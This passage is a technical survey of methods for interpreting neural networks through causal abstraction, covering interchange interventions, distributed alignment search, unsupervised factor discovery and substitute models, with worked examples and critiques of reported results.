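y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

They drop y₃, merge y₁ and y₂, and reduce the merged variable to a single bit, which records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. In the simple model, this bit selects which input to return. They present the result as a constructive abstraction, but it does not meet their definition. On the input (5, 1), y₁ is 4, y₂ is 0 and the output is 5. Setting y₁ to 0 and y₂ to 4 flips the bit, so the simple model predicts an output of 1. The network still returns 5, because y₁ and y₂ affect z only through their sum. The simple model therefore misdescribes the network's intermediate computation,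 even though it gives the right output for every input.

### Interchange interventions

A neuron can take infinitely many values, and nobody knows what most of them would mean under the hypothesis. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using only values that the network itself produces. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations in the part under test. Then the researcher runs it on another input, the base, replacing that part's activations with the recorded ones. Making the same swap in the causal model gives the output predicted for the network.

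A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab works through the adding network example. The hypothesis is that the network computes S₁, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third. The base input is (1, 3, 5), so S₁ is 4 and the output is 9. The source input is (4, 5, 6), so S₁ is 9. In the hypothesized model, replacing the base's S₁ with the source's gives 9 + 5 = 14. If a hidden unit in the network carries S₁, copying its activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 14 too. If the unit carried only the first number, the network would output 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

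By stipulation, the copied activations stand for whatever value the hypothesis gives the variable on the source input. This stipulation can fail before any swap takes place. Geiger and colleagues point out that if two inputs produce identical activations but the hypothesis gives the variable different values on them, the simple model can't be an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

Exact abstraction is rare in trained networks, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted. This is the interchange intervention accuracy:

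IIA = (number of base–source pairs on which network and causal model give the same output after the swap) / (number of pairs tested)

When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the test only compares ordinary outputs. Other pairs put the network into a combination of states that the base alone would not normally produce. A network can therefore label every input correctly and still score low.

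The number of possible tests grows quickly. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples has four input positions, each with three possible shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. Testing one variable on every pair of inputs takes 81² = 6,561 swaps. Testing two variables at once, each with its own source, takes 81³ = 531,441.

### Scoring two networks with the same labels

Networks A and B are small enough to test completely. They differ only in h₂, which is ReLU(x₂ − x₁) in A and ReLU(x₂) in B. One hypothesis is that h₂ carries x₂ and the label is "x₁ or x₂". If this is right, replacing h₂ in the base run with its value from the source run should give label 1 if x₁ is 1 in the base or x₂ is 1 in the source.

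The four inputs form 16 pairs of base and source. The prediction is right for all 16 pairs in network B. The table shows network A's label after each swap.

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (predicted 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (predicted 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Network A agrees with the hypothesis on 14 of the 16 pairs, a score of 87.5 per cent. They disagree only when x₁ is 0 in the base and the source is (1, 1). On that source, x₁ suppresses h₂, so the copied value is 0 even though x₂ is 1. A researcher who accepted the hypothesis on this score would miss the suppression and give the wrong cause for the label on (1, 1).

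The score is high partly because many of the tests are easy. In eight of the 16 pairs, x₁ is 1 in the base, so the label is 1 whatever the value of h₂. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful if the swap changes the causal model's output. Only four pairs are impactful, and A passes three of them, or 75 per cent. Even a part of the network with no effect on the label would score 75 per cent over all 16 pairs, since it would fail only the impactful ones.

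One could reject the hypothesis without swapping anything, because h₂ in network A is 0 on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), while x₂ is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. That check rarely helps with a large network, whose activations almost never match exactly on two different inputs. The correct hypothesis for A is that h₂ carries "x₂ and not x₁", which scores 16 out of 16.

### The first large test

The 2021 study applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", came from templates with many quantifiers and negations. The program that generated the correct labels is a tree-shaped causal model. It computes the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between matching phrases, then between the whole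 sentences.

Geiger and colleagues trained two classifiers on this task. One was based on BERT, a pretrained transformer, and labelled 88.5 per cent of the test sentences correctly. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence word by word, and labelled only 46.3 per cent correctly. They asked whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree.

They tested one intermediate variable at a time, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. For each variable they tried many locations in the network, mostly the activations above the relevant words. At each location they took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly and swapped activations between every two of them, giving a million ordered combinations. Testing 14 variables across 11 layers of BERT required 154 sets of experiments, which took more than an hour each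 on average.

They looked for the largest set of examples on which the hypothesis never failed, instead of averaging the results. They drew a graph with a node for each example and a line between two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions. A set in which every two nodes are joined, called a clique, is a part of the input space on which the causal model is an exact abstraction. They counted only cliques with at least one impactful pair. For almost every variable, BERT had a clique containing what they describe as a significant number of examples, while the LSTM's cliques were much smaller.

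The swaps were also more selective than probes. Probes for the relation between object noun phrases succeeded at nearly every location, but swaps succeeded at only a few, and the best location was in BERT's fourth layer. This fits a general weakness of probes, which also find information the network doesn't use.

The result is less surprising because the training data contained the matching phrases as separate examples, each labelled with the relation that the tree assigns to it. BERT was therefore trained to compute the intermediate variables that the experiment later tested for. Without these extra examples, its test accuracy was only 54.5 per cent. The LSTM was also trained on them, so the comparison between the two networks is fair, but the study doesn't show that BERT would have learned the tree from the sentence labels alone.

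### Distributed alignment search

There are too many possible locations to pick and test by hand, and the variable may not sit in a separate group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a method that learns which directions in activation space to swap.

They introduce it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

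h₁ = cos(20°)·p − sin(20°)·q

h₂ = sin(20°)·p + cos(20°)·q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ carries p. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap should make p true, so the output should be "true". But h₁ on the source is about 0.60 and h₂ on the base is about 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false". The hypothesis fails on only this one of the 16 pairs, but one failure rules out exact abstraction.

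Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that equal p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the original rotation changes the hidden layer to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted. The network did contain the variable, but in a direction that did not line up with either neuron.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

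1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions k to give the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply each vector of activations by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹ and let the remaining layers compute an output.
5. Compare this output with the causal model's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

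Only R changes during training. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed, so the search can't teach the network to follow the hypothesis. If the columns of a matrix V are the k directions that R picks out, the new activations are

h′ = h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base)

With k = 1, this is the same operation as setting the value along a single direction, and the source supplies the value.

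The researcher still has to choose k, and a larger subspace gives the search more freedom. A later version, boundless distributed alignment search, also learns the subspace's size. It replaces the fixed number of dimensions with soft boundaries that training adjusts together with the rotation, as Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bucketing the Good Apples*.

### What the search found

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two classifiers that made no errors on their tasks. The first was a small ReLU network with three hidden layers that learned hierarchical equality. Its input is two pairs of objects, and the label is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious hypothesis has two intermediate variables, one per pair, that each represent whether the objects in that pair match.

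The second classifier was a BERT model for a simpler inference task, in which two sentences differ in one word. For example, "taxi" entails "car", so a sentence about someone in a taxi entails the same sentence about a car. A negation reverses the relation. The hypothesis has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether there is a negation.

The table gives the best scores from the layer where the search worked best. The last column shows the result of replacing the learned directions with the groups of neurons closest to them. Guessing would score about 0.5.

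| Task | Variables in the hypothesis | Learned rotation | Closest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality (layer 1 of 3) | both equalities | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Equality | first equality only | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Equality | identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Inference (layer 9 of 12) | word entailment and negation | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Inference | word entailment only | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Inference | identity of the first word | 0.96 | 0.50 |

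These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. On the equality task, a search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 for the two-variable hypothesis. The paper prints the same nine scores for this search on the inference task, which is probably a copying error.

The rotation makes a large difference in both tasks. A researcher who had tested only groups of neurons would have concluded that neither network used the proposed variables. On the equality task, the search also separated the hypotheses clearly, because it found a rotation that worked for the equalities but none that worked for the identity of the first object.

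The inference task is less clear-cut, because the identity of the first word also scored 0.96. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation to split the subspace for word entailment into parts that carry the individual words. This scored up to 0.98, so the subspace held both words, and the network may not yet have computed whether one entailed the other. The same test on the equality network scored 0.51 at best, which suggests that this network had computed the equality and discarded the objects. A perfect score for a variable can thus mean that the network has only stored the values from which it will later compute that variable.

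A high score is weaker evidence for the proposed model when the alignment has more freedom. When Geiger and colleagues applied the search to untrained networks, scores stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

These experiments are also limited because their hypotheses describe how to do the task correctly, and the networks either made no errors or had their errors removed from the test. To explain why ResNet50 mistook tennis shorts for a racket, an engineer would need a hypothesis that predicts the mistake.

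### Combining partial models

Most scores fall well short of 100 per cent and are hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70 per cent of its swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest that the network may do different things on different inputs, so that several simple models are each right for some inputs.

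Researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, as a classifier that adds three numbers x, y and z between 1 and 10. They then used distributed alignment search to look for each number, each partial sum and the total in every layer. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were present separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, no hypothesis about a single number or a partial sum was fully accurate. The sum x + y scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use z when it processes y.

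One hypothesis, that some part of the network carries the total, scored 100 per cent in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it puts the whole calculation into one variable and leaves out the steps. They use it as a fallback for inputs that no better hypothesis fits.

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own causal model. Variables that belong to the other models are switched off. A combined model might hold, for instance, that the network computes x + y first when x is at most 3, computes y + z first when x is between 4 and 6, and adds everything at once when x is larger. Its strength is the share of inputs that do not fall back on the trivial model:

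strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

To find the groups, Pîslar and colleagues first test every pair of inputs under every candidate model. A pair gets a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, ½ if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. For each model, they then build a group by adding inputs one at a time, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, as long as the average weight stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its model and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

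In Network A, raising the threshold increases accuracy but reduces coverage. Under the hypothesis that h₂ carries x₂, the pairs (0, 0)–(1, 1) and (0, 1)–(1, 1) get a weight of ½ and the other four pairs get 1. The average over all six pairs is 5/6, or 83 per cent, so at a threshold of 80 per cent the hypothesis covers all four inputs. At 100 per cent it covers three of them, a strength of 75 per cent, and leaves (1, 1) to the trivial model.

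Pîslar and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions with two truth values, an "and" or "or", and up to three negations. The task has 64 possible inputs. At an accuracy threshold of 100 per cent in layer 10, no single model covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of models covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. At a threshold of 80 per cent, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference. On the addition task, combinations also covered more inputs than single models at thresholds of 90 per cent and above.

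Combining models increases coverage at a given accuracy, but the accuracy counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. The inputs left to the trivial model may also be the interesting ones. In network A, the only such input is (1, 1), which is also the only input on which x₁ pre-empts x₂.

A list of inputs also explains little unless someone can describe what they have in common. Li and colleagues use similar graphs to find a group of inputs in which at least 98 per cent of pairs succeed in both directions, and then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it. In one test, the language model Gemma-2-2B was given ten short statements about different people and had to answer questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the answer from there.

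Only 24 per cent of all pairs succeeded in both directions. The group on which the hypothesis worked consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Interchange intervention accuracy was 90 per cent on new inputs selected by a rule based on those positions, and 98 per cent on inputs selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features. The hypothesis was therefore nearly right about the ends of the list but wrong about the middle, a difference not visible in the overall figure.

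Their other test on a pretrained model shows that a high score within a group can mean almost nothing. They looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that encodes the language spoken in a city. Accuracy on held-out pairs was only 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent within two groups, one mainly of English-speaking cities and the other mainly of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so success there shows only that the swap does no damage. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages and does not represent language in general.

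## Finding a model without a prior hypothesis

Interchange interventions can test a causal model only after someone has proposed it. People can propose one for addition because they know how to add. If a network has learned a shortcut that nobody suspects, researchers may have no candidate to test. Several methods therefore search for the intermediate variables without a prior hypothesis.

### Grouping inputs by their effects

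Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, considered any system that reacts to images, such as a person, an animal or a neuron in a brain, and asked which feature of an image causes a given behaviour T. They put two images i and j in the same class if showing either one makes T equally likely:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

The notation man(I = i) means that an experimenter replaces the image with i and changes nothing else. The visual cause of T is the variable that records an image's class, so nobody has to list candidate features first.

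In one example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes T more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on T, but a hidden factor produces vertical bars and also makes T more likely, so the two kinds of bar predict T equally well. Painting a vertical bar onto an image doesn't change the hidden factor, so the image stays in its class, but painting a horizontal bar onto an image that has none moves it to the other class.

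Testing every image would take too many experiments. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from rare special cases, images that predict T equally well also have the same effect on it, so one experiment for each group of equally predictive images is enough. In a simulation of the bars example, they trained a network to make the smallest change to an image that would alter T. About 40 per cent of its changes failed at first, and about 6 per cent failed after 20 rounds of experiments and retraining.

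This definition does not give a classifier any intermediate variables, because the label depends only on the image and grouping images by their effect on the label just returns the label. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extends the approach to cases where nobody has specified the effect either, so the method has to group the states of both the cause and the effect. In a neural network, the effect could then be the state of a hidden layer.

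Grouping the four inputs by label gives the same two groups in networks A and B. Grouping them by their effect on h₁ and h₂ gives four groups in B but only three in A, where (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden state. This shows, without a prior hypothesis, that x₂ makes no difference in A when x₁ is on. In a large network, however, two inputs almost never produce identical activations, so a method has to rely on some other structure.

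### Neurons that share causes and effects

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) look for that structure in the links between neurons. They assume that many neurons have similar functions, and so have the same parents and the same children. A few latent variables, called factors, can then connect the parents to the children. In the resulting graph, arrows run only from neurons to factors and from factors to neurons.

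Let A be a table with a 1 wherever neuron i affects neuron j. The assumption is that

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

where Q has a 1 if neuron i feeds factor k, and R has a 1 if factor k feeds neuron j. The symbol ⋄ means that i affects j if at least one factor connects them. With 96 neurons and three factors, A has 9,216 entries, while Q and R together have 576.

Removing the factors from the graph leaves a causal model of the neurons, while removing the neurons leaves a much smaller model of the factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factor model is a causal abstraction of the neuron model. Overwriting a neuron corresponds to changing the equation of every factor that the neuron feeds. For example, if a factor depends on two neurons and a researcher fixes one of them at c, then c replaces that neuron in the factor's equation. A neuron may feed several factors, whereas constructive abstraction assigns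 each neuron to at most one group.

### What anchors make it possible to recover

Without further assumptions, one could split a factor in two and leave every neuron's behaviour unchanged. Saulus and colleagues rule this out by requiring every factor to have at least one in-anchor, a neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one out-anchor, a neuron that only that factor feeds. The researcher doesn't need to know which neurons these are.

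Suppose that three early neurons affect three later ones through two factors, as follows.

| Early neuron | Factors it feeds | Affects b₁ | Affects b₂ | Affects b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃ | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three columns are enough to find the in-anchors. Because a₃ affects every neuron that a₁ affects, and others too, it must feed more than one factor. Neither the row for a₁ nor the row for a₂ contains another row in this way, so a₁ and a₂ are the in-anchors, and their rows list the children of each factor. The same reasoning applied to the columns identifies b₁ and b₂ as the out-anchors. The links therefore determine the factors completely, except for their numbering.

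The values of the factors are less certain, because one can replace a factor with any one-to-one function of itself and leave every neuron's behavior unchanged by undoing the replacement in the equations of the neurons that depend on it. If each factor is a weighted sum of its parent neurons plus a constant, only its scale and zero point are undetermined, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theory does not provide names for the factors in either case.

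These relabellings apply to each factor separately, so they exclude mixtures such as the sum and difference of two factors. A mixture would draw on the neurons of both factors and leave neither with an anchor. Excluding mixtures partly answers the objection that coordinates inside a network are arbitrary, but only if some neurons each correspond to a single factor. The extra linear layers that Harradon and colleagues describe could mix the neurons until no anchors remained, without changing any of the classifier's labels.

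Recovering the links from data requires further assumptions, including that no variable outside the model affects several neurons at once. A neural network's input affects several neurons in the first hidden layer, so this assumption fails if the model leaves out the input. The guarantees may therefore not hold for the test on trained networks below, where the model contains only hidden neurons.

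### Learning the factors

The training procedure chooses one of three options for every neuron and factor: the neuron feeds the factor, the factor feeds the neuron, or there is no link. On each pass it samples a graph G from its current probabilities, computes the factors from the neurons and then predicts the neurons from the factors. The data include ordinary runs of the network and runs in which a researcher has overwritten some neurons. Training maximises the average of

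Σ log p(activation of neuron X | parents of X in G)

where the sum leaves out the overwritten neurons. The solution must also satisfy three constraints:

- **Order.** All the neurons that feed a factor lie in earlier layers than the neurons it feeds.
- **Anchors.** Every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor.
- **Sparsity.** Links make up at most a fifth of the possible pairs of neuron and factor.

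The strict sparsity limit makes the factor model a deliberate simplification of the network's wiring. With 96 neurons and three factors, at most 57 of the 288 neuron-factor pairs can have links. At least 39 neurons therefore play no part in the factor model, even though every neuron in a fully connected network feeds the whole next layer.

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight known factors. In the settings where theory allows recovery up to scale and zero point, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Randomly mixing the true factors still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where the researchers tested this, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. The learned factors' average correlation fell to 0.63 when the equations were nonlinear in both directions, although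 a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

### Networks that recognise multiples of 6

The test on real networks used a task with an obvious algorithm. A number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by 2, which depends on its last digit, and by 3, which depends on the sum of its digits. Saulus and colleagues trained five networks to recognise multiples of 6 among the numbers below one million. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and made almost no errors.

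For each network, the method learned three factors from records of the 96 neurons' activations, without any information about divisibility. The records covered 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 runs in which one neuron was overwritten with a value it takes on some other input, using 500 inputs per neuron.

The factors matched the relevant concepts with an average score of 0.72, against 0.07 for three controls (divisibility by 5, 7 and 11). The score is the randomised dependence coefficient (RDC), which runs from 0 to 1 and detects nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. The table gives the best match for individual concepts, averaged over the five networks.

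| Concept | Correlation | RDC |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The overall score of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with these figures, since even the three highest RDC values average only 0.58. It is safer to rely on the individual figures, which give strong evidence for one variable, which distinguishes even numbers from odd ones. The correlation with divisibility by 6 adds little further evidence. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that correlates at 0.80 with evenness would correlate at about 0.36 with divisibility by 6 without holding any other information about it.

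The controls are also weak, because a factor that merely copied the network's label would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3, but almost none with divisibility by 5, 7 or 11. A large gap between the concepts and the controls can therefore arise without any intermediate step. The correlation of 0.80 for evenness is well above the 0.45 expected from a copy of the label, but the 0.06 for divisibility by 3 is well below the expected 0.63.

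Saulus and colleagues caution that a low match does not necessarily mean the method failed, because the networks may use another strategy, such as a rule of thumb that works only for numbers below one million. Divisibility by 5, supposedly irrelevant, matched a factor almost as well as the sum of the digits did, and the researchers suggest the networks might sometimes rely on it. When a factor matches no known concept, nobody can tell whether the method failed or found something unexpected, so the method is hard to validate. Setting a factor and checking whether the label changes as predicted would help settle this, but Saulus and colleagues leave these experiments to future work.

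The theory also assumes that the researcher knows the true number of factors. In the divisibility test, Saulus and colleagues tried two and three factors. They don't know how the method behaves when the number is wrong.

### Splitting a hypothesis where it fails

Li and colleagues start with the simplest hypothesis, that some part of the network carries the output, because proposing it requires no insight. It predicts that the network will give the base input the source input's label after every swap. They use the cases where this prediction fails to improve the hypothesis.

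The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only inputs that the network gets right.
2. Use alignment search to find a place in the network where the hypothesis does better than chance but not perfectly.
3. Swap activations between every two inputs in a sample, link the pairs where both swaps succeed, and look for densely linked groups.
4. Find out what distinguishes the groups, and add it to the causal model as a new variable.

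Finding the largest fully linked group is computationally intractable in general, so the search in step 3 is approximate. It builds a group from each of the ten inputs with the most links, repeatedly adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked, as long as at least 98 per cent of the pairs in the group are linked. It records the largest group, removes that group's inputs and searches the rest.

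Li and colleagues tried the whole procedure on a logic task. They trained GPT-2 small to read six symbols and evaluate three conditions:

- o₁: the third and fifth symbols differ.
- o₂: the first and sixth symbols differ.
- o₃: the second and fourth symbols match.

The correct label is (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, and the network labelled 99.7 per cent of test cases correctly. The formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃) always gives the same label, so accuracy alone cannot show which formula the network computes.

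The output-only hypothesis was almost perfect at the end of the network's computation, as expected, but scored about 0.78 at an earlier position, in layer 7. Grouping the inputs there produced two groups, one in which o₄ (defined as "o₁ and o₂") was always false and one in which it was always true. Swaps usually succeeded within a group and failed between groups.

This pattern is what one would expect if the earlier position carries only o₃. A swap then gives the base input the source's o₃ but leaves the base's o₄ in place, with these results:

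| o₄ in base | o₄ in source | Network's label after the swap | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | source's o₃ | source's o₃ |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | source's o₃ |
| false | true | source's o₃ | true |

The swap fails only when the two inputs differ in o₄ and the source's o₃ is false. Each of the three conditions is true half the time, so if they are independent, o₄ is true for a quarter of inputs and differs in 3/8 of pairs. Half of those swaps fail, which gives a score of 13/16, or 81 per cent, close to the 78 per cent that Li and colleagues measured. A separate search also located o₃ at this position.

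The next hypothesis added o₄ to the causal model. Alignment search found a location in layer 7 that encoded o₄ almost perfectly and another in layer 5 that encoded it imperfectly. Grouping the inputs at the layer 5 location produced one group in which o₁ was always false, so Li and colleagues split o₄ into o₁ and o₂. The recovered model computes o₄ from o₁ and o₂, then the label from o₄ and o₃. The equivalent formula does not compute o₄, so they conclude that the network does not use that formula.

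The second split is less clear than the first. The separate search located o₁ in layer 5, and by the reasoning in the table, a place that carries o₁ but not o₂ should divide the inputs according to o₂. The result supports splitting o₄ but leaves some doubt about where each part is located.

Step 4 also depends on the researcher's input. To find out what separated the groups, Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, so the right answer was among the features they supplied. A second classifier, trained on sparse autoencoder features, mostly agreed with the first. It showed that the network's activations reflect the division, but a person would still have had to interpret the division. Li and colleagues describe the method as a structured search within a given task rather than fully automatic interpretation.

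The procedure diagnosed failures in the pretrained language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B but produced no new variables. In the test with a list of statements, other researchers had already found the weak spot in the middle of the list by checking positions one at a time. The grouping recovered it without checking each position, but did not show how the model retrieves answers from the middle.

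For the languages of cities, only about 10 per cent of pairs succeeded in both directions. The English-speaking group separated first, and the Spanish-speaking group separated only when the search allowed more groups. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features predicted a city's group with 90 per cent accuracy, but its most heavily weighted features were only loosely related to the languages. Looking at the cities in each group was more informative than reading the feature descriptions.

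### Other ways to assume less

Four further methods reduce what the researcher has to specify. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) requires a list of possible answers and a rule for swaps instead of a whole algorithm. To find where a language model represents the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, a researcher would list the option labels in order and specify that the base question should take the source's position. The model's own probabilities supply the expected answer. The method then learns a subspace, much as distributed alignment search does. With equal data and training, the two methods were about equally accurate on a multiple-choice task.

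Because the targets come from the model, the method can also capture the model's mistakes, which hypotheses based on the correct algorithm leave out. Muratore and Mathis applied it to Gemma-2-2B on science questions, about 80 per cent of which the model answered correctly. When the model had answered the source question wrongly, swapping the learned subspace transferred the wrong answer in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with 72.1 per cent for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The researcher still has to name the variable, and the method doesn't reveal the steps that lead to it.

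Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, needs no named variable at all. This method shrinks the network by replacing some neurons with constants or with weighted sums of the remaining ones, and treats what is left as the causal model. One version replaces the neurons with the lowest scores on

variance of the activation × squared length of the outgoing weights

Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the network's function nor the score. When Asiaee rescaled neurons this way, a common method that uses only the variance chose sets that overlapped no more than expected by chance. But the score is not invariant to mixing neurons, so the choice of coordinates still matters.

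Asiaee tested the reduced models with interchange interventions on image classifiers. In a small network for CIFAR-10, keeping 192 of the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer preserved the label after 85.8 per cent of interventions. This fell to 67.5 per cent with 128 neurons and 48.3 per cent with 64. In a larger network for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, keeping 32 of 64 channels preserved the label after only 36.9 per cent of interventions. A model with a few dozen variables, small enough for an exact search for causes, would therefore be quite inaccurate for these networks, and its variables would still be unnamed.

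In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) looks for groups of neurons that jointly affect another neuron. To suppress a group, the method changes the input until the group's activations fall, so the network only enters states that an input can produce. But changing the input can also change everything else that depends on it. In a network that Bleher built by hand, the strongest links ran in both directions between early and late neurons. A late neuron cannot affect an early one, so these links show only which neurons change together.

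The graphs of Bleher's trained networks, which had at most eight hidden neurons, contained up to 365 neurons and single and joint links, compared with at most 23 for the hand-built networks. Networks with random weights gave graphs of similar size to the trained ones, so a complex graph is not evidence that a network has learned anything. Random-weight networks would also be a useful control for the other discovery methods.

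Discovery can also start from the whole activation space. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides this space into multidimensional subspaces using only the distribution of the activations. Most of the subspaces were interpretable, but the division was still too coarse. The subspaces could serve as candidate variables, and researchers could use interventions to find the links between them.

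### Assumptions, cost and scale

The factor method and the grouping method rely on different kinds of prior knowledge.

| | Saulus and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | the number of factors | a task, a first hypothesis and features that might separate the groups |
| What must hold in the network | a few factors connect the neurons, each with anchors | a partly successful alignment fails in a regular way |
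| Main cost | training 60 versions of the factor model per network | swapping activations between every two inputs |
| Largest case with new variables | 96 neurons, one clear variable | GPT-2 small, a logic task with a known formula |
| Largest network tested | 96 neurons | Llama-3.1-8B |

The factor method learns all its variables at once, while the grouping method finds them one at a time. The number of swaps needed for grouping grows with the square of the number of inputs. Li and colleagues used 512 inputs for the questions about lists, which requires 261,632 swaps for a single place in the network. They expect interacting variables to make large groups harder to find, and nearly all their hypotheses had a single variable.

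Neither method has a published test on an image classifier. The grouping method looks easier to adapt, because the output-only hypothesis predicts the result of every swap from the network's own labels and requires no labels for ears or wheels. A person would need to describe the pictures only after the groups had formed, by saying what the pictures in one group have in common.

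## Training a substitute model on named concepts

The methods so far look for variables inside the network. Another approach, which needs little or no access to the network's internals, is to train a second model, called a substitute, to imitate the classifier's predictions. Because the researcher designs the substitute, its intermediate variables can have names from the start, such as "wing shape" or "noisy restaurant", and nobody has to work out what a neuron means. But the classifier itself may not contain these variables.

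The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes substitute models that agree with the original classifier on a finite set of inputs from those that give the same output on every input in the domain. None of the four designs below matches the classifier on every input, so it matters how closely they match it and on which inputs.

### Causal discovery on the classifier's predictions

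The method in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) needs only the classifier's predictions and a collection of images whose visible features people have labelled. It uses causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from patterns of statistical independence. For example, if the presence of rectangles is correlated with the prediction across all images, but not among images with a circle or among images without one, then rectangles probably do not affect the prediction.

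Their algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden variables that affect several of the measured ones. The main rule they impose is that a prediction cannot cause a feature of the image. FCI then draws one of three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction, or none:

- An arrow means that the feature is a cause of the prediction.
- A two-headed arrow means that a hidden factor affects both.
- An arrow with a circle at its tail means that FCI can't rule out either possibility.

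Sani and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on the bars example of Chalupka and colleagues. Vertical bars and circles made the label 1 more likely, and circles also made rectangles more common. They trained a network on 5,000 such images, then withheld the circle labels from FCI. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and joined rectangles to the prediction with a two-headed arrow. Both results are correct, and the two-headed arrow indicates that an important variable is missing from the list.

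For a network that sorts birds into nine groups, they merged 312 labelled attributes into 26 and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most consistently as causes or possible causes of the network's output. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, effusion (fluid around the lungs), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and infiltration appeared most consistently.

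The X-ray result is weaker than it looks because Sani and colleagues compared 120 pneumonia images with 119 images whose radiology reports listed no findings. Any image with effusion was therefore a pneumonia image, so a network that recognised pneumonia by some other sign would still make predictions that correlate with effusion. FCI had only 239 images with which to distinguish such a network from one that used effusion.

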